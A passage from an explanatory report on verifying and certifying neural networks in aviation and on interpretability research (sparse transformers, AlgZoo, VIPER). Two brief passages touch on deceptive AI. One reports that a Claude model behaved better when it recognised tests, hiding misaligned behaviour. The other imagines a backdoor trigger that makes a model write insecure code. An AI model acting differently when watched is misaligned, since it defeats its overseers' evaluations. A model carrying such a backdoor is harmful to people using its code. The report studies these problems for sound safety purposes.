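Engineers can also state meaningful properties for networks that take images. Researchers working on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera put a second network in front of it, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes these four inputs instead of an image, so engineers can state requirements in terms of where the aircraft is. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It remains unproved whether those include everything a real camera might see, such as an unfamiliar shadow or a wet taxiway.

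### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending proof to far more capable AI systems, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

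The analysis of Boeing's network had the same parts on a small scale. The world model was the geometry of two aircraft flying at equal speeds, the specification was the 2,000-metre limit, and the verifier was Marabou. The proposal would apply the same approach to systems whose actions have much more complicated effects.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea under Dalrymple's direction. Its early grants paid largely for theory, especially mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications together. The proofs depend on such languages, but the languages don't provide an accurate model of any particular part of the world.

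Critics regard that as the main weakness. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough to turn it into a guarantee about the most serious dangers. To prove that a newly designed DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one needs a model of what it does inside a human body. If the model leaves out the mechanism that causes the harm, the sequence can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

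Supporters can answer that every proof about a physical system rests on assumptions. The seL4 proofs hold only if the hardware works, and Astrée's results hold only if engineers have given it the right sensor ranges. A world model also doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that could. Experts can read and criticise a written model, which they can't do with a network's weights.

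This answer is convincing where the relevant science is good. Engineers know how aircraft move, and they have useful models of electricity grids. The answer is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody can write down everything a person might do after reading its advice. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would be too broad for anyone to prove much with it. AI systems might help to write better models, but people would still have to review them, and if a model were a trained network, its reviewers would again have to read weights.

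## A cruise-altitude network goes through aviation certification

Collins Aerospace, whose engineers analysed Boeing's collision-avoidance network, has also developed a much less critical network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would show that it meets the rules for aircraft equipment. Collins did not have to explain the network's weights, because DO-178C does not require this for software whose mistakes would do so little harm.

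### What Collins and the FAA agreed

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the function, Recommended Cruise Level, uses a compact neural network instead of a computationally intensive algorithm. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so a bad recommendation would normally do little more than waste fuel. The function is therefore at level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives.

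Collins chose such a modest function on purpose. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a business-aviation conference that the network offered no new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. That test took more than a year of work with the FAA.

The FAA uses documents called issue papers to settle questions that its existing rules leave open. Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, its intended operating conditions, where the training data came from, and how Collins selected the data and trained the network. The paper also gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper recording the agreed means of compliance, which applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

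This agreement does not approve a product. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has approved equipment containing the network or that any aircraft carries it in service, and no later announcement of either appears to be public. Neither source gives the network's size or error rate.

Unlike many others, this network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's on as many simulated flights as they like, much as they could compare ACAS Xu's networks with the table.

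### Which objectives the weights escape

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* goes through DO-178C's objectives one by one to see which a trained network could meet at level D. It shows which objectives level D removes, though it isn't about the Collins network, and the FAA's issue paper may rest on different reasoning.

The analysis assumes that engineers finish training the network before the software process begins. The trained network then takes the place of the low-level requirements, and programmers write code from it. The written requirements that guided training count as high-level requirements.

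| Objective | Can a trained network meet it? | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes, they are ordinary text | Applies | Applies |
| Object code satisfies the high-level requirements and withstands abnormal inputs | Yes, through testing | Applies | Applies |
| Low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable | No, because they consist of weights | Applies | – |
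| Tests cover the low-level requirements | No, because nobody can say what each weight requires | Applies | – |
| Tests cover the code's structure | Yes, but a single test can be enough | Applies | – |
| Parameter data files are correct and complete | Not for a large network | Applies | Applies |

The last objective is awkward because it still applies at level D. Weights fit the description of parameter data well, since they can change what a program does without changing its object code. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from a parameter data file, which is impossible for a large network, according to the analysis. Under its proposed workaround, programmers would build the weights into the program so that they are not treated as parameter data and the objective does not apply.

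Putting the weights in the program instead of a separate file removes an objective without changing the network's advice or giving reviewers any more information. The Air Force's rule on data files stops developers from escaping review by moving behaviour out of the code, but at level D nobody has to review the code, so developers can escape a check by moving behaviour into it.

The standard treats conventional software at level D the same way. A badly tangled program could also pass without anyone reading its source code, and it makes sense to spend less effort on software that can do little harm. Collins also supplied evidence about training data, for which DO-178C has no objective. But the agreement gives no reason to think that a network could meet the additional objectives that apply at level C.

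### Two networks for level C

*Runway Sign Classifier* describes an attempt to reach level C by changing the system around the network. The system warns pilots about signs they might miss while taxiing. It runs two networks, each developed to level D, and a conventional program called a safety monitor compares their outputs. Different people built the networks, using different designs and programming languages. They trained one on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane.

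The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks read the same sign and place it in roughly the same part of the image. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the monitor calculates:

agreement = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The designers set the minimum agreement at 0.32. If the boxes are the same size but one lies half a width to the right of the other, the overlap is half a box and the combined area is one and a half boxes. The agreement is then 0.33, so the monitor accepts the answer. A stricter limit would have blocked more answers, and the designers wanted the system to be available more than 95% of the time.

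The safety argument assumes that the two networks rarely make the same mistake. That assumption failed when Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs. Two networks may both misread a sign half covered in snow, even if they were trained on different images. The European regulator, EASA, might also object to the lower level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a reduction simply because a network is part of a larger system.

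### The planned standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has been writing a standard for trained networks since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Their 2025 slides for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describe the seventh draft.

The draft applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. A network that reads camera images, for example, would belong to the same constituent as the program that crops and rescales them. Engineers have to gather evidence about the constituent as a whole. Otherwise, they might test a network on images prepared one way and then install it behind a program that prepares them differently.

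Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the constituent, collect and check data, train the model, and test it against the requirements.
2. In the second V, they turn the trained model into software or hardware under the existing standards, such as DO-178C, and check that it still performs as it did after training.

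In this process, requirements for the data serve much of the purpose that low-level requirements serve in ordinary software. In the runway-sign project, for example, the datasets had to include images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged each image so that a tool could link it to these requirements.

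A reviewer can therefore trace a requirement to images, though not to weights, and can also notice what is missing. These conditions can occur in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, but the written requirements specify only that each condition appear somewhere. A dataset could meet them without a single image of Boston in snow at dusk. Even a complete dataset doesn't show what the network learned from it.

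The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and it does not allow the network to keep learning in service. The committee plans to cover other methods, such as the reinforcement learning that Boeing used, in a second issue. Developers also can't use the first issue if the safety assessment puts the constituent above level C. The first issue leaves out information security, so it would not help reviewers who have to look for sabotage.

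The committee has missed its target of June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The guidance on how to apply it to example systems is due in June 2027. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the answers to them could still change any of the details above.

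### Evidence about the process or about the product

The delay matters most to EASA, which wants general guidance in place before it approves many products. EASA is preparing the rules for AI in aviation that the EU's AI Act requires, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that ED-324 will come too late to support them. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

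EASA's approach centres on learning assurance, which is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process. Developers have to document the path from raw data to finished model, test on independent data, and quantify how well the network will handle inputs it has not seen. They also have to explain the network's behaviour to engineers and certifiers as far as the application requires. Where nobody can fully explain the internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures.

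At first, EASA will accept only networks trained by supervised learning before installation, and none at level A or B. It can approve eligible networks without waiting for the standard by setting special conditions for individual projects. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, such as the one at Collins. Its general policy is to keep existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, but FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, acknowledges that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The agency is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the network they install. It has told manufacturers to expect requirements based on six characteristics of the finished model:

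| Characteristic | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended operating conditions |
| Expected error | How large the errors are likely to be in use |
| Confidence | How good the outputs are, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
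| Data completeness | That the data cover all valid inputs |

The FAA has a good point, because a careful process can still produce a faulty network. But most of the six characteristics are measurements of outputs, and good averages can hide a rare dangerous answer. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour as what the model does outside its intended operating conditions, so an absurd altitude recommendation on an ordinary flight would be an error but not unintended behaviour. Reviewers of conventional code look for unintended behaviour under all conditions.

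Statistical evidence is much more useful at the lower levels. For large aircraft, the usual target for a major failure (level C) is no more than about one in 100,000 hours. Supporting that with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours without such a failure, compared with 4.6 billion for the level A target. Developers can simulate 460,000 hours, although they have to show that the simulator is realistic. The limit at level C in both ED-324 and EASA's policy is therefore reasonable.

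If the FAA and EASA keep asking for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify each network twice. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

### From the trained model to flight code

Engineers can check the step from the trained model to the program on the aircraft, whatever regulators decide about training. They usually train a network on powerful computers and then generate C code for a much smaller flight computer. Rounding makes the outputs of the two versions differ slightly. If the outputs differ too much, tests of the trained model are no longer evidence of how the program will behave on the aircraft.

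Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how much difference is acceptable. Let f be the right answer for some input, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the flight code's output. Then

|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|

One example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The trained model's largest error in testing was 0.55, and the limit was 1.0, so the flight code's output can differ from the model's by up to about 0.45 without exceeding the limit. Reviewers can check the flight code using only this margin and the trained model's outputs, without knowing the true weights.

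The designers also set limits on seven other measures of error. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for, which left a margin of 0.008. Valot and colleagues then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 samples:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, as C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
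| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The margin of 0.008 looks too generous, however, because the formula behind it uses the model's average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose the model is 1 too high on one sample and 1 too low on another, so its average error is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If the flight code makes both errors larger by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by 0.21, but the formula gives a rise of only 0.01. Using the average absolute error instead gives a margin of about 0.003. The 32-bit code is still well within this margin, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes borderline.

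Engineers could avoid margins by making the flight code match the trained model bit for bit. They would have to specify the number formats, the order of every operation, and how the processor stores and rounds each intermediate result. This takes a lot of work, and they would have to repeat much of it whenever the training software changed. ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging trained models, does not even define what should happen when a number becomes too large for its number format.

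Valot and colleagues checked the differences only on sampled inputs, and they leave to future work a proof that the differences stay within the margin for every input. Even with such a proof, the flight code would reproduce any mistake in the trained model. Like the Air Force's comparison of object code, the method shows that the aircraft carries what the engineers tested. That is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they tested enough.

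### An argument for level A

The FAA and NASA are also considering a replacement for DO-178C's long list of objectives where software does not fit them. Under this approach, a developer has to argue that a product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete compared with what the product's users and other stakeholders want.
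- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a hypothetical level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA sponsored the study, and most of the team worked for GE Aerospace. The system keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft.

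The team used an existing network that reduces each camera image to 128 grey values and has only about 2,300 parameters. Its creators had trained it on 179,327 flight simulator images, all showing one runway from a camera on the right wing. The proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing, but these data provide no evidence of how the network would perform with them. The network's mean squared error was four to six times as high on night images as on images from other conditions.

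To establish intent, the developer has to show that the requirements are right and that the training data suit the aircraft's operating conditions. To establish correctness, they must test the network on data separate from the training set, both after training and on the flight computer. These arguments resemble what EASA and the FAA already ask for.

Innocuity is harder to show. In ordinary code, reviewers can look for parts that trace to no requirement and ask what harm they could do. Paul and colleagues accept that they often can't identify such parts in a network, so they instead ask the developer to list every way the network could contribute to an accident and write a requirement that deals with each one. They argue that if every item on the list is addressed, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

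That conclusion follows only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world, and they did not try to make their own list complete. Their method lets experts assess what the network might do by reading and criticising a document instead of examining the weights. This may be worthwhile, but it relies on the experts' ability to imagine failures, whereas a reviewer who traces code can find a fault nobody had imagined.

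A network may give a wrong answer to a normal image, and nothing inside the network can detect this. The study therefore requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if two networks make the same mistake, their estimates agree and the rule raises no alarm. The study does not require the networks to have different designs or training data, so shared mistakes are a serious possibility. It also considers a version of the system with no human to take over, where something would still have to steer the aircraft after the failure was announced.

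Paul and colleagues supply no evidence that the system satisfies any of their three arguments. They wanted to find out what a developer would have to show, and they chose this example from four candidates using a scoring system that gave no weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence. They leave several important questions open, including how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to recognise an unsuitable image. The FAA states that the study is not its policy, so the study does not offer manufacturers a way to certify a network at level A.

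## Language models trained with few connections so that people can read them

Regulators ask for evidence about a network's training and outputs because they can't read its weights. OpenAI has tried to train networks whose weights people can read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with almost all their weights forced to zero. Each neuron, or unit, then has only a few connections, which people can hope to trace.

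Training a model with few connections is probably the closest equivalent in neural networks to using a language subset. As with SPARK, developers accept a restriction during construction to make the product easier to analyse. A simple tool can check that a finished model obeys the restriction, because it only has to count the weights that are zero.

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. OpenAI trained its sparse models on Python code, so they predict how a program continues.

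### Why one neuron serves several purposes

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all weights are nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Suppose that a network has only two numbers to record whether a text contains a date, a web address or a French word:

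| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 | 0 |
| Web address | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French word | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A ReLU unit that receives the first number gives 1 for a date and 0 for the other two. A second unit can detect web addresses by multiplying the two numbers by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. If a date and a web address occur together, their pairs of numbers add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the date detector gives 0.5 instead of 1. If this rarely happens, the error matters little, and the network has stored three concepts in two numbers. But a reviewer can't say what the first number means, because it changes with all three concepts.

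In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To measure how much dense neurons mix different roles, they then trained a smaller, dense layer to reproduce the output of a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

They also tested how well a short description captures what a neuron does. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

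Superposition also makes connections misleading. Concepts stored in the same numbers may have a large weight between them even if they never occur together, and a reviewer could mistake that weight for part of the design. Work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, calls such weights "interference weights".

### Forcing weights to zero

To make a sparse model, Gao and colleagues changed one step of ordinary training. After each adjustment to the weights, the training program keeps only the largest ones in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in a sparse model connects to only a few dozen others, compared with thousands in a dense model.

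One part of the model stayed dense, a table of how strongly each of the model's 2,048 tokens predicts each possible next token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but a reviewer can look up any of them and see what it means, as with the original ACAS Xu table.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the circuit that performs each one. A pruning program searches for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. It freezes every other part at its average value over the training text, so they can't carry information about the current input. The remaining circuit has to reach a loss, or prediction error, of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

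### How one circuit closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the opening and closing marks must match. After `print("hello world`, the model should therefore predict `")`, and after `print('hello world`, it should predict `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections.

The model keeps a list of numbers for each token. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, both single and double. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

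A later layer uses attention, an operation that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It calculates a weighted average of the quote-type values, and the quote detector determines how much each token counts. Suppose that the detector gives 1 for an opening mark and 0 for anything else, and that a token's share is proportional to e^(5 × detector):

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Share of the average |
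|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The average is 0.98, which raises the probability of `")`. With a single opening mark it would be −0.98, which raises the probability of `')`. (The real model's numbers are different, but it works in the same way.)

Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model may mistake a nested list for a simple one when the text is long. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.02 after 100, which is less than the 0.05 that a simple list with one bracket gives after 20.

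The complete model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Reviewers read code to find faults like these, which a test with short lists would miss. But each of the three circuits the researchers worked through took one person about a day.

### Whether the circuits are real

On average over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but did much worse when they froze only the circuit, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

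A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with a value it took on another text, rather than its average. It also swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gave a stronger reason for doubt. Drori trained his own sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But he also used the pruning program to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a genuine task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

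In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Peter was at the store, Maria urged" with "him". Every example used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both names were the same sex. The complete model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have used another method. A reviewer who relied on such a circuit would have had a clear but mistaken explanation of the model.

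Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also fixed the values of some parts of the model at zero instead of at their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less accurate. Still, the experiments show that a small circuit that performs the task may not reflect how the model performs it.

### What the restriction costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models use these circuits inefficiently because their few nonzero weights are scattered through the blocks.

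For this reason, Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have not yet been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and then look for the same patterns in larger dense models.

SPARK's restrictions have far smaller drawbacks than limiting a network's connections, and they guarantee more. A ban on recursion lets a tool calculate a program's stack use, but a zero weight guarantees only that one neuron has no direct effect on another. If every neuron feeds 20 others, one neuron can still indirectly influence up to 20³ = 8,000 neurons three layers later.

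### A review of individual weights

A circuit explains how the network does one task, but the circuit's components may also do other things. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections. A reviewer who wanted to know everything these components do would also have to explain the connections that the circuits don't use.

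Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried something closer to a line-by-line review, examining one nonzero weight at a time to find out when it matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the places where the weight matters.

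To score a function, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the function is true, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

Here L₀ is the normal loss, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight on only where the function is true. The inverse is the result of the same calculation with the weight on only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

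Suppose the loss is normally 2.3400 and rises to 2.3410 when the weight is removed. With the weight active only on tokens where the function is true, the loss is 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight active only on the other tokens, the loss is 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9. The weight counts as explained if the score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for at most half the tokens. A function that chose half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

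For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function was true if the current token was "import" or "from", the words that load other code in Python. This function recovered the weight's whole effect, and its inverse recovered none of it. The nine incoming weights of a neuron that responds to numbers had different explanations, some of which distinguished between numbers with one, two and three digits.

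A function can fit one set of text by chance, so the researchers repeated the test on text that Gemini had not seen. For the strictest figure, they used ten more samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained on new text | Robustly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
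| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the layers that don't perform attention. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the sparse models always did better.

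### What the unexplained weights leave open

Even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights have a reliable explanation. EDS-Scicon had reviewed a similar share of the Chinook's engine software, 17%, when it gave up.

The true share of explainable weights is probably higher, because the functions can use only a few neighbouring tokens. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. The functions also cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

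Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation. If these are counted as explained, the great majority of the weights are explained. The zeros help a reviewer somewhat, since each one rules out a direct connection. But to show that a model never does something, a reviewer has to account for the connections that remain.

The existing explanations also show only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they are based on ordinary text. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. The weights that recognise the phrase might have almost no effect on ordinary text, and the method is least reliable for weights with small effects.

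Developers could try to follow the Air Force's ban on unused code by setting to zero every weight that has no measurable effect, then retesting the model. But the model might get noticeably worse, because thousands of effects too small to measure individually may matter together.

### Explaining models that already exist

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two at every layer with bridges, which translate the internal numbers of one model into those of the other.

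In one experiment, researchers gave the sparse and dense models a text with a double opening quotation mark. They changed the quote-type value in the sparse model to the one for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used small models with four layers.

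The results suggest that the two models represent some things in similar ways. But a reviewer who reads the sparse model is not reading the model that will run. A bridge matches the two only approximately, while the Air Force looks for a bit-for-bit match.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights themselves. They replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

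W ≈ A × B

This puts a new set of units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Each unit takes values from a few inputs, set by A, and passes the result to a few outputs, set by B. Researchers can then switch the units off one at a time to find a circuit.

The method built equally accurate replacements with less than 1% of the data that rival methods use, and its circuits needed fewer connections. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 tables in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, after training the nonzero values further. They replaced only one table in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger Chinese model.

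The main measure was the size of the circuits, which is only indirect evidence that people can understand them. The product of A and B also differs slightly from W, and a reviewer who reads A and B learns nothing about the difference. Developers could avoid this problem by running the model with A and B instead of W, but the model would be slightly less accurate.

### Whether complete understanding is a realistic goal

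This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. In December 2025, one of the field's leading groups, at Google DeepMind, gave up complete understanding as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons, including superposition and approximation errors that show no sign of disappearing. Also, if researchers disable one part of a network, others may compensate, so a test that freezes parts can make an important one look unnecessary. The group saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough to use for the most capable systems.

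Google DeepMind argues that partial understanding is already useful. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers corrected for this without knowing how most of the model worked. They identified a pattern in its internal numbers associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

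Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study, defended the larger goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compared partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing. He conceded that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, and that neurons chosen at random are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

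A sceptical reader replied that relying on even a perfect answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Reviewers of safety-critical software can meet the same demand for a conventional program because its structure limits where they have to look. In a network, hidden interactions could be anywhere among the unexplained weights. Google DeepMind's example exposed one problem without ruling out others, so it doesn't answer this objection. Partial understanding is therefore most useful to a reviewer for finding faults.

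The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has tried to find out how large a network people can fully understand. It requires an explanation good enough to predict the network's accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, the networks have to find the second-largest number in a list:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Did ARC understand it? |
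|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 for the smallest network, very close to the measured rate. In the largest network, ARC could work out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do, but most of the others had too many connections for this. One ACAS Xu network has about 30 times as many parameters.

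ARC's standard is stricter than some reviewers need, because a reviewer may only want to rule out one kind of behaviour. ARC was still able to use its partial analysis, applying what it had learned from the five neurons to design a 22-neuron network by hand. The new network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 99% of the time, which is more accurate than the trained network. ARC understands the new network but still can't explain the trained one.

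## Replacing a trained network with a program

ARC used what it had learned from a trained network to design a better one by hand. Other researchers use a trained network to find a solution, then implement it in ordinary code. Reviewers can apply the usual rules to that code without having to explain the network's weights. This works only if the program performs about as well as the network and is short enough to check.

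### Decision trees that imitate a controller

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a method that turns a network that plays a game or controls a robot into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so programmers can write it as nested "if" statements.

A tree that learned only from games the network played would never see the positions that its own mistakes lead to. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each position, adds this to the training data and trains a new tree. It also favours positions where a bad move does the most harm, by giving each position s a weight:

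weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected score from position s, and Q(s, a) is its expected score if it first takes action a. Suppose V is 10 in two positions. In the first, the ball is far away and the worst move lowers the expected score to 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move lowers the expected score to 9, so the weight is 1 and the position appears ten times as often in the training data. For the video game Pong, this weighting produced a perfect player with 769 nodes (questions and actions), while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

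| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 |
| Making a simulated robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that the tree never loses at simplified Pong. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back. They used a solver to search for any start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not return there within 40 steps. If none exists, the same argument applies after every return, so the tree never loses.

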